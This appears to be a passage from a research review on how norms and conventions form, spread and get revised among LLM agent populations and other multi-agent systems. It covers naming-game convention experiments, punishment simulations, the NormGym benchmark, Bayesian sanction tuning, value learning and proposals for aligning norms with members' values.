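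Populations of 24 agents agreed on one letter, much as simple learners agree on a side of the road. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the populations except those running Llama 2 had settled on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from an even split. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

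The bias appears when an agent has failed with both letters. If it plays Q and meets a partner playing M, then switches to M and meets a partner playing Q, it returns to Q 45% of the time. If it fails with M first and then with Q, it returns to M 85% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, this bias raises the probability of choosing M to 56% by the third encounter. From then on, more agents meet partners playing M and copy them.

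A convention about letters is harmless, but the same process could favour one under which some agents always yield. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the bias, so Ashery and colleagues argue for also testing alignment in groups.

The experiments with language models also included committed agents that always used the letter the population had not settled on. In experiments with people, about 25% of a group had to be committed before the rest changed their convention. Among the language models, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The lowest share was a single agent in a population of 48 running on Llama 3. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Conventions among language models can therefore be much easier or much harder to change than conventions among people.

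### Punishment

Nobody in the naming game has a reason to cheat. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied a case in which agents do. Four diners agree to split the bill, and each can order a budget meal or a more expensive one that the others help to pay for. The prompt gives each agent one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

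- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes those who do not.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, and then always cooperates.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A moralist orders the budget meal and punishes both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compares its payoff $\pi_A$ with the payoff $\pi_B$ of a randomly chosen agent, and adopts that agent's strategy with probability

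$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}.$$

If the other agent is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88%. If it is 2 points behind, the probability is 12%.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations, each with ten meals and eight agents built on Llama 3. In two, the model set the cost of punishment. In the other four, punishing an agent cost the punisher 1 and the punished agent 3 or 6.

| Starting strategies | Costs left to the model | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
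|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that explicit punishment costs drive the emergence of cooperative norms. The results are consistent with this, but the language model contributed little to them. It chose the meal and punishment its prompt prescribed, with 100% accuracy for meals, while the formula determined which strategies spread. The study therefore mainly shows that a language model can carry out Boyd and Richerson's strategies when they are described in words. Each setting had only one run, and the researchers say they need more systematic tests. The charts show strategies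 rather than meals, so some of the reluctant cooperators that "took over" may have been ordering the budget meal.

Boyd and Richerson also showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. The same strategies could therefore sustain a norm that the poorest diner always pays.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gives agents more influence over their norms. Altruistic or selfish agents that depend on a shared resource choose whom to punish, revise their own beliefs about what is right, propose a norm for the community and vote on it. How long a society lasted depended heavily on the model. Societies typically lasted about 30 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, whatever the initial norm, and often reached the 50-round limit with DeepSeek-R1, especially from a selfish start. With most other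 models, they collapsed earlier. Given these differences, the results for the diners simulated with Llama 3 may not hold for other models.

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents punish unfairness towards others, and that their response varies systematically with the size of the inequity and the cost of enforcement. When policies treated agents unequally, prosocial behaviour declined, and the erosion of norms spread through the agents' social network.

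### Agents with values and moral commitments

Other researchers write values into the agents and observe the results. In *Learning to Be Fair* (ICLR 2026), agents with different roles, relationships and moral commitments negotiate over resources in two scenarios. Their values are expressed as commitments in plain language rather than as weights in a formula. The agents reflect on the outcomes and give one another feedback in words, so their idea of a fair division can change. The study assesses allocations with standard metrics and also considers procedural justice and subjective satisfaction.

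This design treats fairness as a norm that agents work out together. The reward-shaping methods cannot do this because their designers fix the principle in advance. But agents in this design can agree on an unfair division. If they persuade the poorest member to accept an unequal share, satisfaction may rise while the minimum experience falls. Agents that run on the same model may also agree because they start with the same opinions, rather than because one persuaded another.

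Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, represent values more formally, with eight desires and a social value orientation. This is the angle that Fleur uses to weight an agent's reward against other agents' rewards, but Lin and colleagues calculate it from how satisfied everyone is:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{S_{\text{other}}}{S_{\text{self}}}\right).$$

Satisfaction $S$ is the average gap between the current and expected levels of the desires, plus a constant that keeps it positive. The model generates several actions, and the agent picks the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within the range for its type.

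Suppose the constant is 5, the agent's desires are on average 2 points below the expected level, and those of others are 1 point below. The satisfactions are then 3 and 4, and the angle is 53°, which is prosocial by the usual ranges. If the others fall to 4 points below, their satisfaction drops to 1 and the angle to 18°, which counts as individualistic even though the agent cares about them as much as before. The angle therefore reflects how satisfied others are relative to the agent, and the permitted range limits inequality. For prosocial agents, this is closer to Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion than to Fleur's weighted sum, in which a gain for one agent can make up for a loss to another.

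Both satisfactions are positive, so the angle always lies between 0° and 90°. Psychologists associate competitive people with negative angles, which cannot occur here, so Lin and colleagues must use a different range for their competitive agents.

They tested the agents in simulated schools, workplaces and families with GPT-5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5. The same models rated how natural and humanlike the behaviour was. In the school, the new agents averaged 4.80 for naturalness, against 4.36 for the best of four other designs. The scores fell only slightly as the number of agents rose from 4 to 32. Ratings by language models are weaker evidence than a comparison with people.

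Agents labelled altruistic did not always cooperate more than those labelled prosocial. In a class election, 56% of altruistic agents' actions were cooperative, compared with 28% for prosocial agents, but in a dormitory with two students the figures were 15% and 22%. The dormitory figures come from five runs of six steps, or about 60 actions for each type, so chance may explain the difference.

Lin and colleagues say that the class election captures the formation of collective norms, but they measured only cooperation, competition and the two ratings. They did not test whether agents came to expect certain behaviour of one another or reacted when another agent departed from it. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2025) gives simulated hunter-gatherers different moral dispositions and measures their evolutionary success, so it studies how those dispositions fare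 more than any norm between the agents.

### Prompts, training data and newer models

Language models' training texts include accounts of famous experiments. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the naming-game results look the same whether the agents develop a convention or reproduce an experiment they have read about. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model relying on memory would ignore the course of the game and converge on a predetermined symbol. It adds that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models. These are good reasons to doubt that the models simply recalled a result, but a model could still have learned from its training texts the general strategy of copying a partner after a mismatch.

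Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested such doubts. The study used twelve models with downloadable weights, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. It put them through 9,115 runs of the naming game and four other experiments. Conventions formed again, but at first there was little sign of negotiation, as all the agents saw the ten names in the same order and tended towards the same ones. When each agent got its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention reliably, although they took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order at every encounter, so this problem does not affect their result.

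Other findings depended more on the prompt's wording. One model's cooperation rate changed by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions. Another model stopped forming conventions when its character description came as a table instead of a sentence. Most changes that kept the information the same had no effect. Behaviour shifted in 8 of 71 such comparisons, against 56 of 111 in which the content changed. Relying on a single prompt is still risky, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report spending considerable time adjusting their prompts until the agents responded accurately.

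Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs of familiar games to separate memory from reasoning. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder received 40 points for refusing an offer, so it should have refused anything lower. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Bin Tareaf concludes that convention formation is robust and that the other findings support only exploratory claims. That conclusion may be too harsh for stronger models, which the study did not include.

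The emergence of conventions is also the result that other researchers have repeated most. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) covers seven families of models, in naming games where different models played together. The stronger model's convention took over, and influence within a family followed the models' ranking. Larger models repeated the majority view in their memory more firmly, which led the others to adopt it. If people's personal agents ran on different models, those who could afford the strongest might set the conventions for everyone. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the naming game to different networks, but reuses responses that other researchers had extracted from four models, so it is not a new test of the models themselves.

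Nobody seems to have repeated Ren and colleagues' café experiment or Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' dinner experiments with 2026 models. Newer models would probably follow the prompts at least as well, but it is less clear whether they would accept the same norms, because each generation is trained differently and may express different views on smoking or punishment.

### Familiar norms and hidden ones

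A model can correctly answer questions about many human norms and still be poor at learning a new one. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on familiar norms. They used 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about knocking on doors, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat to the elderly. They asked eight questions about each one, such as what the norm was, whether somebody broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender.

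The models answered 95% of the questions about the stories correctly and 84% of those about the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5% respectively. The hardest cases involved metanorms, in which a bystander punishes others for failing to punish. The median score on these was 75%, compared with 96% for ordinary violations.

The scores for images are less impressive than they look because six of the eight questions have yes-or-no answers, and "no" is correct in 25 of 36 combinations of question and story type. A model that identified the norm and its subject correctly and answered "no" to everything else would score 77%, about what the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored on the comic strips.

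In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary norms so that prior knowledge would give agents no advantage. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents and pursues goals such as ordering at the counter and leaving. It does not know the local norm, which might require a zigzag queue or forbid a certain exit. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and write it down. It then has to complete new tasks without further learning, and succeeds only if it finishes without breaking the norm.

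| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of the tasks on the familiar layouts, so the tasks were not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's success more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, which shows that it had failed mostly because it had not learned the norm, rather than because it could not follow it.

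People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best of about four attempts on each of 25 norms, while the models' figures are averages over all 50. Li and colleagues included people mainly to check that the tasks were solvable.

The models learned mostly from their own violations. Seeing others break the norm helped less, and seeing others comply hardly helped at all. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being sanctioned, but it revised the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learners could learn just by watching, but they chose from a list of candidate norms, whereas a language model has to come up with the norm without such a list.

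Learning this way harms the community, since the newcomer has to break a norm before it learns much about it. Norms are also easier to learn in NormGym than in most real communities, because they never change and sanctions are immediate and public. Training did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others, its success rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

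The arbitrary norms keep models from relying on what they already know, but they also leave out the question of whether a norm deserves to be followed. Some reserve doors or seats for agents of a certain group, identified by shirt colour. A newcomer that understood such a norm and ignored it as unfair would score worse than one that complied.

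## Revising norms and values as a society changes

The norms in NormGym stay the same while a newcomer learns them, but in a longer-lived society a norm that suits today's members may not suit later ones. One reason is that members come and go. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that new technology, economic shifts and new regulations also change the conditions in which a norm operates. They note too that some people discover what they prefer only when they have to act on it, so a norm may have been a poor fit from the start. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues add that a system's objectives may change.

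Emergent norms can adjust by themselves, as Cha's did when the traffic reversed, but they adjust to the agents' rewards, regardless of what the members value. Other researchers have looked for ways to revise norms deliberately while a system is running.

### Adjusting sanctions on a ring road

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, proposed a supervisor, a program that monitors a running system and revises norms that appear ineffective. In 2020 the same three researchers extended it to adjust the sanctions for several norms at once. Their example is a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The city council wants short trips and few halted cars, but it does not know which fines would achieve this. The answer may also depend on whether the road is crowded or has an obstacle on it. The supervisor works in a loop:

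1. It records, in each set of conditions, whether cars obey each norm and whether the road meets the council's objectives.
2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.
3. If the chance of meeting the objectives is below a set threshold, it takes the conditions with the worst results and decides whether each norm needs more or fewer violations.
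4. It estimates how many drivers would have a reason to break each norm at each possible fine, and picks the closest untried set of fines that should produce the desired change.
5. It applies the new fines and starts again.

For step 3, the simplest strategy compares two probabilities for each norm $N$ in conditions $c$:

$$P(O \mid N \text{ obeyed}, c) \quad \text{and} \quad P(O \mid N \text{ broken}, c),$$

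where $O$ means that the road meets the objectives. If the first is higher, the supervisor tries to reduce violations. If the second is higher, it tries to increase them, usually by lowering the fine, because a norm can do harm when everyone obeys it.

Step 4 relies on how much drivers would pay to break a norm. The simulation has four types of driver. One would pay up to 2, another up to 1, and the other two nothing. If each type makes up a quarter of the traffic, everyone has a reason to speed when the fine is 0, half do at 1, a quarter at 2 and nobody at 3. Suppose 40% of drivers speed at a fine of 1 and the supervisor wants fewer violations. It raises the fine to 2, at which at most 25% would speed. If only 20% had been speeding, it would raise the fine to 3 instead, because up to 25% could still speed at 2, so that fine might not reduce violations.

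The researchers ran 12 experiments with different mixes of drivers and different limits. Each experiment had 256 possible configurations, because each of the two norms could have any of four levels of fine in each of two sets of conditions. They started the supervisor from every configuration and compared six strategies for step 3. The best strategy estimated how far violations of both norms had to change together, and needed about six revisions on average. In the hardest experiment, only three configurations met the threshold. The best strategy found one after about 12 revisions, while the others took between 20 and 52.

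The researchers say that a random search would explore 98.8% of the configurations on average in the hardest experiment and 62.5% in the easiest, but these figures are the worst cases. On average, a search that tried new configurations at random would find one of the three good ones in the hardest experiment after about 64 tries, a quarter of the total. In the easiest experiment, which had 96 good configurations, it would need fewer than three tries. The supervisor's learning therefore helps when good configurations are rare but makes almost no difference when they are common.

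A serious objection is that the method needs a central supervisor with perfect records of violations and a correct estimate of what drivers prefer. According to *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), research on normative multi-agent systems typically assumes a central monitor with perfect access to the system's state. Such a monitor is hard to build for a large network, and the drivers have no say in the supervisor's decisions. In an alternative by Miralles and colleagues, several assistant agents each propose a change based on similar past cases, then vote on the proposals.

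The supervisor can learn different fines for a clear road and a blocked one, but the researchers assume that the drivers and their preferences stay the same. If new drivers with different preferences arrived, much of what the supervisor had learned about fines might no longer apply.

Fines may also be unfair. A fine of 2 deters everyone except the "BraveRich" type. The council's objectives are average trip time and the number of halted cars, so the supervisor could settle on fines that let only the rich speed. Ajmeri and colleagues make the related criticism that methods for revising norms often consider only effectiveness or compliance and ignore the members' values.

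### Learning what members value

An authority that wants to take values into account needs up-to-date information about them, and surveys take a lot of work to repeat. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) propose learning values from comparisons and observed behaviour. Their method learns what each value means in a given setting separately from how much weight each person gives it.

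In their example, a traveller can drive through the city or take a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, which reflects travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, which reflects fuel use. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the traveller weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. The traveller therefore takes the highway, although it is slower and efficiency has the higher weight.

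Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. A weight of 2 does not by itself mean that the traveller cares twice as much about time as about fuel. If time were measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the city route would then win with a total of −9.2 against −9.6.

The first stage learns what the values mean. Experts compare two routes, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, on one value at a time and indicate how strongly they favour one. The method expresses their answer as

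$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}},$$

where $A$ is the route's score on that value. An answer of 0.5 means that the routes are equally good. For sustainability, the highway compared with the city route gives $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. A neural network assigns a score to each stretch of road, and training adjusts these scores until they reproduce the experts' answers. This is a form of preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns rewards from comparisons.

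Observing behaviour would not be enough for this stage, because a person who always takes the best of three routes does not reveal how the other two compare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, so the rankings are the same. The proof requires that a chain of comparisons in the training data link any two routes.

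The second stage learns one person's weights from the routes they take. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would travel. It compares how often the agent and the person use each road, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The program needs many observations because a single choice gives it little information about a traveller's values. Let $w$ be the weight the traveller puts on efficiency and $1-w$ the weight on sustainability. If the traveller takes the highway, the program can infer only that $w$ is below about 0.73. The traveller might not care about time at all, or might care about it more than fuel.

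Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, a firefighter chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating people or containing the fire, in 1,200 possible situations. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. Learning what the values mean is especially hard in this setting. The other problem uses 714 road segments based on Shanghai's network and has three values, including comfort. The difficulty there is that the values are correlated, so the same route may suit drivers who weight them differently.

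Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set the simulated agents' values themselves, so they could check the learned values against the true ones. These agents choose by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, but people may not. The researchers plan to study how well the assumption holds outside simulations.

They also assume that everyone in a society understands a value in much the same way, which they acknowledge is not always true. Some people may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, and others an equal division of work. As a society changes, its members may change what they mean by fairness as well as how much weight they give it.

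Existing norms can also distort the evidence about values. The model can include fines among the consequences of an action, but a program that left them out would wrongly count fear of punishment as a value.

### Tracing harmful norms in a network

A harmful practice can spread even if nobody's values have changed. Alqithami's framework is meant to detect such practices in networks of learning agents, trace them to the agents responsible and intervene. The designers first declare norms, such as a rule that the Gini index must stay below 0.3, and choose a statistic $Z_t$ to monitor for each. The detector then accumulates evidence of a shift:

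$$S_t = \max\{0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta\}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the statistic's usual level and $\delta$ is a margin for random variation. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the Gini index is usually 0.20, the margin is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.12. If the index rises to 0.27 and stays there, $S_t$ grows by 0.05 at each step, and the detector raises the alarm at the third step. If the index returns to normal after one step, $S_t$ falls back to 0.

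The framework assigns responsibility by tracing chains of influence back from a harmful event. It gives a chain of $k$ links a weight of $0.8^k$. If agent A influenced the event directly and agent B influenced it through one intermediate event, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so A bears 56% of the responsibility and B 44%. The links come from statistical tests of whether earlier events help to predict later ones, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The framework penalises the agents with the most responsibility. If an agent keeps offending, the framework "patches" the agent's policy with a component that blocks forbidden actions. It can also restrict communication between agents that seem to be colluding.

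Alqithami tested the framework in two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common fund. The main study had 87,480 runs with 10 to 100 agents, up to 10% of them malicious. Compared with ordinary learners, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the 324 settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%, and left total reward almost unchanged. After malicious agents became active, the median time to an alarm was 71 steps. When 10% of agents were malicious, the framework's main suspect was correct in 97% of the cases in which it produced a ranking.

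The table gives results for the resource game without malicious agents. The hard limit is a fixed rule that blocks greedy requests from every agent.

| Agents | Violation rate, ordinary learners | Violation rate, framework | Gini index, ordinary learners | Gini index, framework | Gini index, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.161 |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
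| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.093 |

Most of the violations remained, and inequality rose in the two larger societies. The hard limit eliminated violations, produced less inequality and gave a higher total reward in all three societies. Alqithami treats it as an ideal for comparison and notes that it does not identify who is responsible. Still, if designers can describe a forbidden action precisely enough to block it, the hard limit seems the better choice here.

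Patches alone reduced violations about as much as the full framework, whereas penalties alone did no better than ordinary learners. A patch is itself a hard limit, applied only to selected agents. These results contradict Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are sufficient. The benefit shrank in larger societies. With 500 agents, violations fell by 1.5%, or by 4.1% when some agents were malicious.

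Alqithami also offers a theorem that bounds the long-run violation rate by

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $H$ is how many steps a penalty lasts, $\lambda$ is the penalty per step and $g$ is the most an adversary can gain. The theorem only requires the total penalty $\lambda H$ to exceed $g$, which is not always enough to make the bound useful. With the published values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 25 for $H$, a total penalty that exceeds the gain by 1 gives a bound of 125%, which rules out nothing.

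The framework also cannot detect a kind of harm that nobody anticipated, since it checks only for violations of declared norms. At the junction, it would flag the east-west drivers' delays only if someone had declared a limit on unequal delays. The norms are fixed once the system starts, so if the members came to reject one, the framework would keep trying to restore it.

### When norms and values fit

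Ajmeri and colleagues propose to monitor the fit between norms and values directly. They define a system as being in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that members can act on their values without breaking the norms. This differs from an equilibrium in game theory, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. They distinguish six kinds of misalignment, with examples about masks and vaccination.

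| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and that person's values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone does not wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and the society's values | A lung patient works with people who do not wear masks |
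| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic |
| A norm and the society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask norm |

A rule that once matched most people's values can stop matching them when circumstances change, even if the values stay the same. Suppose a railway company requires masks and fines passengers without one. Each passenger gives health a weight of $w$ and comfort a weight of $1-w$, and supports the rule if $wr > 1-w$, where $r$ is the risk of infection. At the height of the pandemic $r$ is 1, so everyone with a weight above 0.5 supports the rule, say 80 passengers out of 100. Later $r$ falls to 0.25 while the passengers' weights stay the same, and only the 15 passengers with a weight above 0.8 still support the rule. If the fine keeps 90 passengers in masks throughout, compliance stays at 90% even though most passengers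 now object to the rule.

Ajmeri and colleagues suggest looking for other signs of misalignment, such as repeated violations, objections, falling trust and people's emotional reactions to enforcement. Agents could also test a norm by deliberately violating it when the risk is low and the violation promotes a value, and then explaining why. If many passengers go without a mask and give the same reason, the company has better evidence that the rule no longer fits than it would from a single passenger.

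The company can then respond through norm revision, in which an organisation changes its norms from above. It could require masks only when infections are high, or only in one carriage, so that the lung patient still has somewhere safer to sit. Value reflection instead takes place within each member. A passenger who repeatedly cannot satisfy both the rule and her own values may reconsider how much weight to give other people's health. She may also recognise a preference she already held but had never put into words.

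Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points between these processes. At the first, a shift in values triggers a revision of the norm. For instance, passengers might lose confidence that the company can protect their health and stop complying in large numbers. At the second, a norm has a lasting effect on values. Passengers might get so used to masks that they keep wearing them in flu season after the rule has ended. If the company could estimate how close it was to either point, it could revise the rule before compliance collapsed, or decide to resist pressure for a change.

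How often the company revises the rule also matters. Passengers would not know what others expected of them if the rule changed every day, but a rule reviewed only every few years could outlast the pandemic.

The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. It does not give formulas for measuring misalignment or locating the tipping points, which Ajmeri and colleagues hope to study with game theory and simulations. Any such measure would have to combine different people's values. In the railway example, the lung patient is probably among the 15% of passengers who still want the rule, even though such low support seems a good reason to drop it. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures for groups to account for minority values but do not specify how.

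### Whether to change people's values

Norm revision adapts a rule to the people it governs, but Ajmeri and colleagues also propose "influencing the values" of a system's members. They argue that an organisation that changed only its norms might have to keep adjusting them to temporary or unusual demands. If members never reconsidered their values, lasting conflicts would make the norms increasingly rigid or complex. People sometimes change their priorities for good reasons, as the passenger might after talking to the lung patient.

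An organisation able to shape its members' values could make almost any norm fit those values. If east-west drivers at the junction came to believe that they ought to wait, norms and values would be aligned, but the same drivers would still be waiting. An organisation therefore needs a separate check on how members fare, such as their minimum experience. How it influences them also matters, because information about lung patients leaves a passenger free to disagree, while repeated fines may wear down her objections.

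Ajmeri and colleagues include several safeguards. An agent should query the person it represents "when necessary" as it re-evaluates that person's values. The agent's decisions and explanations should reflect any change, so that others can audit it. The process should be controlled and transparent, keep people involved, and respect autonomy and pluralism. An organisation's procedure for choosing between revisions of a norm should be fair and hard to manipulate. They also accept that a system can work well near equilibrium and that disobedience may be desirable, so an organisation need not eliminate dissent.

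These safeguards mainly prevent an agent from changing its record of a person's values without that person's knowledge. The phrase "when necessary" could still let an agent reorder someone's values without asking. Requiring consent for every change would be safer but would interrupt people more often. The safeguards do less to protect people from pressure by the organisation. If fines wore down a passenger's objections, an audit would still find that her agent represented her new values accurately. She would be better protected if she could contest the rule without being fined, but the agenda does not specify whether the low-risk violations it recommends would be exempt from sanctions.
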